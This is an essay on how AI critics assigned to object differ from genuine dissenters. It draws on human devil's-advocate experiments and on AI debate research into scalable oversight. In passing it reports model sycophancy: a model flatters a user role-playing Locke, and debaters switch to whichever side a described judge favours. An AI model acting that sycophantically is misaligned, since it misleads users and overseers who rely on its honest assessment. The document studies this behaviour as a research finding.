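# Assigned Contrarian Roles and Genuine Dissent in AI Critics

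## What separates an assigned critic from a genuine dissenter?

An AI critic is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that someone uses to look for errors in work such as a scientific paper, a program, a forecast or another model's answer. AI critics have become more common because AI systems produce work much faster than people can check it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes organisations that let one model audit another for this reason. A critic is useful if its objections point to real errors, and that depends partly on how the person words the request.

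Suppose an analyst concludes that a shop's new checkout page raised sales by 8%, overlooking that the page went live in the same week as a discount. She gives a model her report and tells it to "argue against this conclusion". The model replies that one week is a short trial, that sales vary with the season, that customers may have reacted to the page's novelty, and that the discount could explain the rise. She then opens a fresh conversation and asks the same model, "is this conclusion right?" This time the model can answer yes. If it answers no and names the discount, she learns something she couldn't have learned from the first reply, because the instruction to argue would have produced objections even to a flawless report.

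In the first conversation, the model was an assigned critic, which is a person or model instructed to object, or to argue a given side, regardless of what it would have concluded on its own. A devil's advocate is an assigned critic who argues against the view a group favours. Genuine dissent is an objection that a critic raises because of its own assessment and would not raise if it judged the work correct.

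Assigned critics are common in current systems. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) uses a model as devil's advocate in a group that is choosing a supplier. Its prompt includes a summary of the prevailing opinion and an instruction to make the others reconsider. The essay-marking system in *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) includes a "Skeptic" that may only give critical analysis, not a score. Neither prompt gives the critic the option of replying that the work is fine.

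An assigned critic can also be a genuine dissenter. The analyst's assigned critic listed the discount among its four points, and it might have raised the discount without any instruction. Models also don't always follow the assignment. *When Roles Fail* (2026) calls it "role-prior conflict" when a model assigned to challenge a well-supported statement endorses it instead.

### What "genuine" can mean for a model

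When we call a person's objection genuine, we usually mean that she believes it. Whether language models believe anything is disputed, but we can still use the word for a model's objections if we mean it only as a description of behaviour. Three tests define the word in this sense.

To tell a genuine dissenter from an assigned critic, one compares the objection with the model's prior position, which is the answer it gives when asked the question with no role and no opponent. The comparison is necessary because, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, a debater assigned to defend the true answer need not believe it. The wording of an objection is a poor guide to the model's position. In an exchange in *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a user writing as John Locke puts forward an empiricist view of knowledge, and the model at first flatters him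 and agrees. After the researchers steer it towards the character of a sceptic, it respectfully disagrees, yet its recorded choice between two fixed answers stays the same.

A mismatch with the model's prior position is evidence against an objection, but it isn't conclusive. The prior position may have been a hasty answer, and an instruction to look for faults may make the model read more closely and find one it had missed.

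The stability test is whether the objection survives rewording and repeated sampling. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a single reply may be an accident, and a small change in phrasing may reverse it. Carro and colleagues used both repetition and paraphrase to establish what positions their debaters held, and still call the method "relatively weak". An objection can also be stable for the wrong reason, such as when a model objects to everything.

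The correction test therefore matters most. It consists of repairing the error, leaving everything else unchanged, and submitting the work again. Suppose the analyst repeats her trial with a random half of the customers on the old page and the discount open to everybody. If the model drops its complaint about the discount and accepts the result, the complaint depended on the flaw. If the complaint stays, or an equally serious one replaces it, the model would have objected anyway. Chen and colleagues build this comparison into their materials by giving each task two versions with the same pool of evidence. One version recommends an option that meets all the user's requirements, and the other recommends an option that breaks exactly one of them.

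The idea resembles Robert Nozick's 1981 proposal that a belief tracks the truth when the person would not hold it if it were false and would hold it if it were true. Becker and Black, in *The resilience of sensitivity*, report that critics have objected on almost every ground to making the first condition a requirement for knowledge. Those objections matter less here because the correction test makes no claim about what a model knows and requires only that it behave differently on two versions of a text.

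An objection can pass all three tests and still be wrong. A model may consistently mistake a sound step in a proof for an error and stop objecting only when someone rewrites the step. Its objection is genuine dissent, but it is also spurious, meaning that it sounds plausible but identifies no real error. Whether an objection is assigned or genuine therefore doesn't establish whether it is correct. Measuring a critic's accuracy requires counting how many of its objections identify real errors.

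### Counting right and wrong objections

The detection rate is the share of real errors that a critic reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of all correct items that the critic rejects. It is easily confused with the false-flag share, which is the share of the critic's objections that are wrong.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 conclusions are wrong, that a critic objects to each conclusion at most once, and that its objection to a wrong conclusion always names the actual error. The last assumption is generous, because a critic can reject a wrong conclusion for the wrong reason. Chen and colleagues record separately whether a rejection cites the requirement that the recommendation actually broke, which they call a "right-reason hit". Under these assumptions, three invented critics compare as follows.

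| Critic | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True objections | False objections | Objections that are right | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant objector | 100% | 100% | 100 | 900 | 10% | 0 |
| Ordinary critic | 70% | 10% | 70 | 90 | 44% | 30 |
| Careful critic | 70% | 2% | 70 | 18 | 80% | 30 |

In the ordinary critic's row, more than half of the objections are wrong even though the false-alarm rate is only 10%, because there are nine correct conclusions for every wrong one. The share of objections that are right depends on how many conclusions are wrong. If half of the 1,000 conclusions were wrong, the same critic would make 350 true objections and 50 false ones, so 88% would be right. If only 10 were wrong, about 7% would be right. The mix also matters when researchers use planted errors, which are mistakes they insert on purpose to score detection. If every second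 text in a test set contains one, a critic's objections look far more trustworthy than they would on work that is mostly sound.

Somebody also has to check each objection. Suppose each check takes an hour and always gives the right verdict. Checking the constant objector's objections then takes 1,000 hours, or ten for each error found. Checking the ordinary critic's takes 160 hours, about 2.3 per error, and checking the careful critic's takes 88 hours, about 1.3 per error. The constant objector misses nothing, but only because the person has checked everything, which she could have done without a critic.

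Missed errors also do harm, and in some work the harm is serious. Chen and colleagues add the miss rate times the harm from a miss to the false-alarm rate times the harm from a false alarm. With the counts in the table, replacing the ordinary critic with the constant objector adds 810 false alarms and prevents 30 misses, so the change is worthwhile only if a missed error is more than 27 times as harmful as a false alarm. That may well be true for a bridge design. In routine work, the number of false alarms can make a critic unusable. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), an account of an AI evaluator in educational software, reports that the evaluator's failure in production was the number of false alarms it raised.

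### Why constant objection carries no information

The constant objector's 10% is the same probability of error the analyst had before she consulted anyone, and Bayes' rule explains why. The critic's detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more often the critic objects to wrong work than to correct work. An objection multiplies the prior odds of error by that ratio. Here the prior odds are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. The ordinary critic's ratio is 70% / 10% = 7, so the new odds are 7 to 9 and the probability of error rises from 10% to 44%. The careful critic's ratio is 35, and the probability rises to 80%. The constant objector's ratio is 1, so the probability stays at 10%. Medical statisticians use the same arithmetic for diagnostic tests, and *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* describes a test with likelihood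 ratios of 1 as uninformative.

A critic that objects only some of the time can also have a ratio of 1, as when it objects to 30% of wrong conclusions and 30% of correct ones. A judge that approves of everything fails in the opposite direction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that such a judge gives a set of answers a perfect score whatever their true accuracy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* illustrates the point with a parable. One of two boxes contains a diamond, and a clever arguer offers to argue for the box whose owner bids more. He writes his conclusion at the bottom of the page, then fills the space above it with every sign that favours that box. A curious inquirer lists the signs for both boxes before writing down a probability. Different signs would have changed the inquirer's conclusion, but the arguer's depended on which owner paid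 more.

The arguer can still provide evidence. He might mention that the box has a blue stamp, and if boxes with diamonds bear blue stamps more often than empty ones, the stamp is evidence no matter who points it out. Yudkowsky's sequel, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, concerns how much such a fact should count when an interested party has selected it. The same true report can support opposite conclusions, depending on the speaker's rule for choosing what to report. For example, a coin favours either heads or tails by two to one, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone tosses it ten times and reports that tosses four, six and nine came up heads. If the speaker chose those three tosses before seeing any result, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker's rule was to report every head and no tails, the other seven tosses were tails, and the odds are 16 to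 1 that the coin favours tails.

An assigned critic is told to report what counts against a conclusion, so the analyst should not add up its four points as if they were a fair sample of the considerations. She can still look up the date of the discount. She can also learn from the strength of the case, because it is usually harder to argue convincingly against a true conclusion than a false one. If a capable model told to attack finds nothing better than the length of the trial, that is mildly reassuring. The likelihood ratio of 1 therefore applies only to the fact that the critic objected. The points themselves may still be useful evidence, but someone has to check them, and a critic that always objects does not reduce that work.

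### Readiness to object and the ability to tell

Critics can differ in discrimination and in objection threshold, and a single accuracy score mixes the two together. Discrimination is how well a critic tells wrong work from correct work, regardless of how readily it objects. The objection threshold is how strong the evidence of error must be before the critic objects. This distinction comes from signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) applies the framework to language models.

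Suppose the critic scores each conclusion by how suspicious it looks. Wrong conclusions tend to score higher than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. Discrimination is the distance between the groups, and the threshold is the score above which the critic speaks up. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the distance is d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations. This gives a d′ of about 1.8 for the ordinary critic and 2.6 for the careful one.

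The careful critic is therefore better at the job, not just more reluctant to raise an alarm. If the ordinary critic had only raised its threshold until its false-alarm rate fell to 2%, its detection rate would have dropped from 70% to about 40%. Someone who looked only at false alarms would have missed that drop. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) similarly warns that a stricter prompt for an AI judge may move the threshold, damage the model's grasp of the material, or both, and that only a separate test can show whether discrimination has stayed the same.

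The constant objector's threshold lies below every score, so it objects every time. We therefore can't tell from its objections how well it discriminates, though its discrimination may be excellent. The same is true of the analyst's model when it is instructed to argue, which is why asking the plain question can draw out a judgement that the instruction hides.

### Whether an objection is right, and what it does to the listener

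The discussion so far has assumed a listener who checks objections perfectly. Real listeners don't, and an objection can affect them in ways that have little to do with whether it is true. A false objection may send the analyst back to her data, where she finds a real but different mistake, or it may persuade her to abandon a correct result. A true objection may fail to persuade her because she knows the model was only playing an assigned role.

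In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill prefers sincere opponents to assigned ones but accepts assigned ones as a substitute. He argues that even if the received opinion is true and every objection to it fails, people still need to hear the objections, because otherwise they will not understand the grounds of their own view. They should hear them "from persons who actually believe them", who will do their utmost for them. Where no such opponents exist, he wants the most skilful devil's advocate to supply the arguments. Psychologists have tested experimentally how well assigned critics replace sincere ones. One reason to doubt that they do so well is that, as *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes, people in the role can struggle to argue points they do not believe.

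The two questions also need different measurements. To score an objection, a researcher needs to know whether the work contains the alleged error. Scoring its effect requires comparing listeners' answers from before and after they heard it, and counting both the right answers that became wrong and the wrong ones that became right.

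## What did experiments with people find?

In 2001 Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues published two experiments on whether a devil's advocate can replace a sincere dissenter. They kept the dissenter's words the same and changed only what listeners believed about her reasons for speaking. Nemeth describes both experiments for general readers in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

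### The same words from a dissenter and an advocate

In the first experiment, reported in *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, four people sat at a table behind partitions and communicated by computer. They discussed a personal injury case and had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing among eight bands that rose in steps of $75,000 from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". The researchers had pretested the case and knew that people would favour a low award. Every participant started below $150,000.

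The researchers had written all the messages on the screens in advance, so none came from the other people at the table. Each participant learned on the first ballot that two of the others agreed with her. In one condition, the remaining person agreed as well. In the other two conditions, he made the same arguments for high compensation, which participants understood either as his real opinion or as a devil's advocate role the experimenter had assigned him.

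Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted the thoughts and noted whether each was the participant's own or a paraphrase of something she had read, and whether her thinking favoured her own position or considered both sides. People who had faced the apparently sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own, and they considered both sides. Facing the advocate led people to produce more thoughts in support of the position they already held, although an advocate is usually appointed to make people question their position.

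These measures describe how people thought, not whether they reached a better answer. The case had no correct award, so someone could have weighed both sides carefully and still moved from a reasonable figure to a worse one.

The participants also did not know the advocate's real opinion. They may have assumed that he privately agreed with them, which would have been a good reason to ignore him. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* by comparing a sincere dissenter with three kinds of advocate. Participants did not know what the first advocate believed. They knew that the second agreed with the majority she was arguing against, and that the third believed the position the experimenter had asked her to argue.

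Groups of four discussed a management problem over eight rounds. The dissenter, an accomplice of the researchers, typed the same prepared comments in every condition. The participants then wrote as many solutions as they could, and the researchers scored the number and quality of the solutions.

The advocate who believed her own case is the most informative of the three, because she differed from the sincere dissenter only in having been asked to argue. She held the same opinion and used the same words, and everyone knew that she meant them. Yet only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions, and those solutions were also more creative. The three advocates did not differ from one another on any measure.

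Nemeth's account gives the direction of these results but not the sample sizes or effect sizes. This matters most for the finding that all three advocates did equally badly, because a small experiment can easily miss a moderate difference between them.

Neither experiment used a sincere dissenter. The "sincere" dissenter in the first was fictitious, and the one in the second was reading from a script. By the definition used for AI critics, both were assigned critics whose listeners didn't know it. The experiments therefore measured the effect of believing that a dissenter is sincere. They could not test whether sincerity changes what a dissenter says, because the researchers had deliberately removed any such difference.

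### Groups with real disagreement

Other psychologists have studied dissenters who chose their own words. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. They wanted to know what would stop a group from looking mainly for information that supports the option it already favours. In some groups all three members had privately chosen the same option, and in others they had split two to one. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate.

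A real split in opinion did more to prevent the one-sided search than the advocate did. The researchers identified confidence as an important link between disagreement and search, which fits the idea that people look for contrary evidence when they feel less sure.

This agrees with Nemeth's results, but it doesn't isolate the same cause. A member who really preferred another option presumably had her own reasons for it, while an advocate in a unanimous group had to invent some. The real dissenters may have had more influence because the others took them seriously, because they made better points, or both.

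In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) used a similar design to study why groups persist with a losing course of action. Participants first stated individually how they would divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then formed groups whose members agreed or disagreed, and gave some groups a devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, the tendency to persist fell in groups that had both a real disagreement and an advocate. In this experiment, the advocate seems to have supported real dissent rather than substituted for it.

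That is hard to reconcile with Nemeth's second experiment, in which combining the role with a real belief brought no benefit. However, the tasks were different, and Greitemeyer and colleagues studied groups whose members talked to each other, so an advocate could respond to the others. There appears to be no direct replication of either 2001 experiment, successful or failed. The 2009 study is the closest later test, but it did not hold the arguments constant. A later article on learning groups, *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups*, sums up the research as showing that natural dissent works better than contrived dissent. The evidence tends to support this, but the claim that sincerity alone makes the difference rests mainly on Nemeth's two experiments.

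### Assigned critics compared with no critic

An assigned critic can be less useful than a sincere one and still be better than no critic. Management researchers have tested this with devil's advocacy, in which someone attacks a proposal, and dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also offer a rival proposal.

In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found that groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made better strategic decisions than groups using ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. To find out why, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, compared each group's work with that of its own members. Groups using either technique produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member. Consensus groups did not, so by this measure they gained little from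 meeting.

Researchers have also compared the techniques with an "expert" approach, in which decision-makers work from analyses and proposals prepared by staff. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that past research found both techniques better than this approach. But *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, an experiment that delivered the criticism in writing or on videotape, describes the earlier results as conflicting.

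It is also unclear which technique is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared the two in 25 groups working on a complex planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate stated better assumptions but took longer to produce their plans.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, cite two reviews, including Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, for the conclusion that such techniques improve group decisions. They caution that the improvement may not come from the dissent at all. A group that has to present a proposal, hear criticism of it and then respond is following a more orderly procedure than a group that just talks, and the order alone could help.

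The management studies and Nemeth's experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they use different comparisons. A manager whose team agrees on everything usually has no sincere dissenter to turn to, so the relevant comparison for her is between an advocate and no criticism, and the advocate does fairly well in that comparison. The advocates also had different jobs. Nemeth's followed a script, so they could not contribute anything the sincere dissenter did not. An advocate who examines a real proposal may find a real flaw, which the group can use whatever it thinks of the advocate's motives.

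Nemeth makes an exception for one kind of assigned criticism. In an interview with Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital. After its staff decide to buy a stock, they must spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and then answer questions about it. Nemeth says this is "like a clone of authentic dissent". The memo is still an assignment, but it takes far more work than playing a part for ten minutes, and much of the benefit she describes goes to the person who writes it. She cites no comparison of the firm's decisions with and without the memo.

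### Can a mistaken dissenter help?

Nemeth argues more broadly, including in *Minority Influence Theory*, that dissent improves thinking even when the dissenter is wrong. One of her examples is the Catholic Church, which appointed a devil's advocate to argue against each candidate for sainthood from 1587 until it abolished the traditional position in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had publicly called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant, but Nemeth guesses that hearing it still led to better scrutiny of the evidence.

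Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on a problem with a correct answer. Groups of three students had to choose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. Candidate C was the best, with seven good attributes and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad.

No student in the main conditions saw the whole list. The researchers gave every member all the good points of the three weaker candidates but only some of the bad ones, and split most of C's good points among the three members. Each student therefore saw four good points and two bad ones for every weaker candidate, and three of each for C. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the group has all the information it needs but no member can identify the best choice until they pool it. In trials of the material, 87% of people who saw everything chose C, compared with 11% of those who saw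 one member's share.

The students each chose a candidate privately, and the researchers then formed groups based on those choices. In the table, "wrong" means any candidate other than C.

| What the members preferred before they talked | Groups | Groups that chose C | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 | 7% |
| Different candidates, all wrong | 46 | 12 | 26% |
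| Different candidates, one member right | 42 | 26 | 62% |
| Comparison groups whose members saw all the information | 19 | 19 | 100% |

Groups whose members disagreed did better than unanimous groups even when everybody was wrong. The videotapes suggest that this was because they went through more of the evidence and so came across more of the scattered points in favour of C. They talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 in unanimous groups, and mentioned 71% of the available information instead of 54%. They also spent less of the discussion repeating facts that everyone already knew or that suited the speaker's preference. In one unanimous group, the members named the candidate they preferred, found that they agreed, and ended the discussion without exchanging any information.

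Disagreement among members who were all mistaken raised the success rate by 19 percentage points over unanimity, and having a member who favoured C, the right candidate, raised it by another 36. Whether two members opposed one or all three disagreed made no difference. Almost three quarters of the groups in which each member favoured a different wrong candidate still chose a wrong one.

The benefit of mistaken dissent is also the less certain of the two results. Its p-value is 0.044, just under the conventional 0.05 limit, and the researchers could not assign students to groups entirely at random because they needed particular combinations of preferences. In the 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus that introduced this kind of problem, groups given conflicting information (12% success) did no better than groups given information that favoured a single wrong option (24%).

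The design also favours dissent. Every unanimous group in the hidden-profile conditions started with a wrong answer, and its members always held the missing facts between them. More discussion could therefore help such a group but could not lead it to abandon a correct answer. Applied to AI critics, the experiment shows what an objection can do when the work contains an error, but it cannot measure the harm done by a false alarm.

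### Why listeners might respond to sincerity

Nemeth's main explanation is the dissenter's conviction. A dissenter who openly disagrees with a majority because she believes her position takes a social risk, since people tend to dislike those who disagree with them. When the others see her accept that risk, they consider that they may be wrong. A devil's advocate risks much less because everyone knows she is following instructions. In the interview with Schlitz, Nemeth attributes the effect to the dissenter's belief, not to the information she provides.

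Belief can't be the whole explanation, though, because participants in the second experiment knew that one of the advocates believed what she said. Their response to her also counts against another explanation, in which listeners reason that an advocate would have objected whatever she thought, so they learn nothing from her objection. That reasoning is sound when they don't know her opinion. But these participants did know it, so they had learned as much from her as from the sincere dissenter and should have responded to both in the same way.

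A second explanation is that people see no point in trying to persuade someone who is playing a part. People who disagree with a sincere dissenter may try to change her mind, which requires working out why she thinks as she does. An advocate will keep objecting whatever they reply. This would explain why the advocate who believed her case failed, since her role still required her to keep arguing. The explanation is plausible, but the two experiments varied the label as a whole and could not test the explanations separately.

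Persistence is the remaining possible explanation. Nemeth writes that a dissenter has to persist in her position, and earlier research gives some support to this. People exposed to a minority that held the same view over time remembered material better than people exposed to no minority, but a minority that changed its view brought no such improvement. Persistence alone cannot explain the results of the second 2001 experiment, because the advocates followed the same script as the sincere dissenter through all eight rounds and so were equally persistent. Persistence may impress people only when they think the speaker is free to stop.

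### What carries over to an AI critic

Because the arguments were identical in Nemeth's 2001 experiments, the experiments tested only how listeners react to them. The results don't show whether a model told to object would produce better or worse objections than a model asked for its opinion.

Even for people, it is uncertain whether arguing against one's own view makes the arguments worse. *All mouth and trousers* describes a lie-detection experiment in which interviewers asked people to defend an opinion about a protest and then to argue against it. Those who had told the truth were now arguing against their real view, while those who had lied were arguing for theirs. The researchers expected the truth tellers to sound less plausible, immediate and clear at this stage, but they sounded more so. The researchers think the most likely reason is that the wording of the question was simplified.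 If so, how well people argue against their own view depends partly on how the question is worded.

Of the explanations for the listener's reaction, conviction applies least clearly to a machine. A model loses no friends by objecting, so its objection shows no courage, and a user who thinks that models have no beliefs will see no conviction in anything it writes. Such a user might treat all of a model's objections, even those based on its own assessment, as Nemeth's participants treated the advocate's. Another user might be impressed by a model that contradicts her without being asked, particularly if it usually agrees with her.

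The difficulty of arguing with someone in a role carries over more directly to AI critics. An analyst who tells a model to "argue against this conclusion" knows it will keep arguing however well she answers, so she has little reason to look for a good answer. A model that is free to change its assessment can concede a point, but the concession may not mean much, because many models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user even when their own answer was better.

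An instruction is enough to make a program hold a position. Unlike a program, a person who repeats an unpopular objection for eight rounds gives up time and goodwill. Listeners who understand this have less reason to take a program's persistence as a sign that it has found something wrong.

The effect of the objections also depends heavily on what the reader knows about the prompt. The analyst wrote the instruction herself, so she is like the participants who knew about the advocate's role. If she forwards the four objections to a colleague without mentioning the instruction, he may take them for the model's own verdict on the report and think harder than she did.

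## Does a model argue differently for a side it was told to take?

Nemeth's 2001 experiments did not settle whether being assigned a side changes what a critic says. This is easier to study with language models, because researchers can have a model argue either side of a question as often as they like and compare its arguments with its prior position.

### Debate, consultancy and the choice of side

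Much of the evidence comes from work on AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Two models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which answer is right. The method relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge can question it but hears no opponent.

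Experimenters usually assign the sides in a debate because two capable models with a free choice would often pick the same one. Assignment also lets experimenters make each model argue both answers, so that neither wins just because it got the easier side. But the debater defending the wrong answer is an assigned critic of the right one, so its performance is weak evidence of how a model argues when it objects because it has found a mistake.

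In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues introduced "open debate", in which one model chooses the answer it will defend and its opponent has to defend the other. They wanted to know whether a model can convince a weaker judge of an answer it already favours, even when that answer is wrong.

In consultancy, a consultant assigned a side at random argues for the wrong answer half the time. A consultant that chooses its own side does so only when it gets the question wrong, but then nobody argues against it. Kenton and colleagues found that when models chose their answers, judges accepted wrong answers less often in open debate than in consultancy. The opponent in an open debate is an assigned critic, so this is some evidence that an assigned critic can protect a judge from another model's mistakes.

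Choosing a side doesn't prove that a model holds that position, however. The model may pick whichever answer looks easier to defend.

### Arguing for and against a prior position

Carro and colleagues therefore measured the models' prior positions before the debates. They collected 300 questions without agreed answers. Most were moral dilemmas, and 50 were contentious questions such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each answered every question five times, in at most 50 words and without the option of staying neutral. A model's most frequent answer counted as its prior position. The researchers then reworded the questions and discarded those on which any model's answer changed. This removed more than half of the questions, leaving 145.

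Before some of the debates, the researchers asked a model which side it wanted to defend. They told it that its goal was to convince the judge, and described a judge whose character clashed with the model's prior position. For example, a model that had put duty ahead of retribution faced a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge would like, but rarely did so when the prompt left out the judge's description.

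Carro and colleagues call this sycophancy, but it was also a reasonable way to follow the instructions, since the prompt made persuading that judge the goal. Either way, the model's choice depended on its audience, so letting a model choose its side does not guarantee genuine dissent. An analyst who says she is proud of her report before asking for criticism may give the model a similar cue.

In the main debates, every pair of models debated every question, with each model arguing both sides in turn. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words and was not allowed to concede. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model, then decided which side was right. It was told to stay objective and was not given a character to play.

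The researchers measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A debater with rating E₁ should beat one with rating E₂ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)),

so a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time. They treated each model as two separate players, one arguing for its prior position and the other arguing against it.

All four models had higher ratings when they defended their prior positions, though the size of the gap varied, and the consultancy results showed a similar pattern. In the debates where the speakers took turns, Claude Sonnet 4 had nearly the same rating as o3 when both defended their own positions, but it fell so far behind o3 when arguing against its own that its overall rating was much lower.

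A second test seemed to give the opposite result. The researchers showed another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments that the same debater had written on the same question, one for its prior position and one against, without saying which was which. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the argument against the prior position as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The debaters were also slightly more aggressive when they argued against their prior positions.

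Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, though they doubt that this comparison holds for models. A simpler explanation is that the two judges had different tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku read a whole debate and chose the right position, while GPT-5-chat compared single arguments on one quality at a time. An argument for taking a bribe can be very clear without convincing anyone that taking the bribe is right.

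That example is close to the actual questions, because many of them were one-sided. One was whether a judge should accept a large sum to let a defendant go despite clear evidence of guilt. Another was whether a personal trainer should claim certifications he doesn't have. On questions like these, the debaters' prior positions probably matched the debate judge's view.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts support this suspicion. It judged each question 24 times in the debates where both sides wrote simultaneously, and on average it picked the same side in 84.5% of those verdicts, whichever models were arguing. Prior positions may therefore have won because they were easier to defend or because the judge already agreed with them. Having each model argue both sides controls for differences between the models, but not for differences between the positions. A better test would have two models with opposite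 prior positions argue the same side of the same question before the same judge. If the model that already held that position won more often, the advantage would come from its belief (or whatever corresponds to belief in a model).

None of the questions had a correct answer, so neither the ratings nor the win rates show which arguments were sound. If models do argue more persuasively for positions they hold, whether that helps or misleads a judge depends on whether the position is right. The debaters were models from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers leave open whether more capable models behave the same way. A model also did all the judging, and human judges might react differently.

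The result on quality is another reason not to infer a model's position from how well it words an objection, because its arguments against its own position may be at least as clear and well supported as its arguments for it.

Carro and colleagues also found an advantage for the last speaker. When the second debater could read the first's argument before replying, the judge favoured the second debater in five of the six pairings. A critic of a finished report also speaks last, unless the report's author gets a chance to answer.

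### What happens when one model has to disagree

Models in a discussion can also change their positions, which the debaters in that experiment were not allowed to do. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) set up committees of two or three models to discuss 50 survey questions on political and social issues, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Each model first answered alone. At every later turn, it replied to another member's message, stated how far it agreed with that message, and gave its own current answer to the survey question. The other members saw only the reply.

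At each turn a model also received one of three tone instructions. The friendly instruction was to look for common ground and concede readily. The neutral one added nothing. The hostile one was to look for weaknesses in every position, including the model's own, and to agree only if still convinced after trying hard to refute the other side. Even the hostile instruction did not assign the model a conclusion.

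The tone of the instruction had a large effect on how strongly the models agreed. Depending on the committee, they reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under the friendly instruction, 65% to 92% under the neutral one, and only 10% to 19% under the hostile one. Under the hostile instruction, committees made up of copies of one model mostly shifted from strong to qualified agreement. Committees that mixed model families moved further towards disagreement, but only 9 of the 7,797 replies in the whole study expressed strong disagreement.

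The models rarely changed their own answers. In the two-member committees they did so in about 4% to 5% of turns, and across all committees more than 90% of final answers matched the initial ones.

The discussion about university education shows that a model can criticise a message's reasons while agreeing with its conclusion. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, both completely rejected the statement. Under the hostile instruction, Terra attacked two of Inkling's reasons, including the claim that university is a fundamental right, but strongly agreed with Inkling's conclusion. Inkling accepted both corrections and kept its answer.

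Qian then tested real opposition by replacing a reply in recorded discussions between two models from different developers. Qian privately instructed the replying model, the challenger, to oppose the central conclusion of the message it was answering and not to mention the assignment. The other model, the recipient, answered the challenge, and the discussion ended there. Qian compared 300 of these cases with the same points in the original discussions.

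| | Original discussion | Forced disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger strongly agreed with the recipient | 52.3% | 0% |
| Recipient strongly agreed with the challenger's reply | 50.0% | 6.3% |
| Recipient leaned towards disagreeing with the reply | 25.7% | 76.0% |
| Recipient changed its answer to the survey question | 6.4% | 7.7% |

The rise from 25.7% to 76.0% reflects recipients disagreeing with the challenger, which had just attacked their conclusion. A recipient that kept its view would naturally do that, so the rise is not a sign of success. Forcing a model to disagree produced much more argument, but the difference in changed answers was only about four cases in 300.

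Qian measured how strongly two of the recipient models still endorsed their own earlier statements, using the probabilities they assigned to each rating from 1 to 7. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B rated its earlier statement 6.76 after neutral filler text and 5.54 after a forced objection. Inkling's rating fell only from 6.99 to 6.79. Qwen apparently endorsed its reasoning less strongly after the objection, but it rarely changed its conclusion.

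The recipients did not know that the challenger was following an instruction, so their resistance can't be the reaction that Nemeth observed in people. They may have resisted because forced objections are weaker, or because these models keep their opinions whoever challenges them.

In the ordinary discussions, when a model in a mixed pair leaned towards disagreement without being assigned to, the other changed its answer in about 20 of 176 turns, or 11%, compared with 7.7% after forced disagreement. This comparison is rough, because models presumably disagree on their own when a question is more open, whereas many of the forced challengers had to attack a view they shared. Some of the unforced disagreement also occurred under the hostile instruction. The difference is therefore weak evidence that genuine dissent is more persuasive, and the main finding is that both kinds usually failed to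 change the answer.

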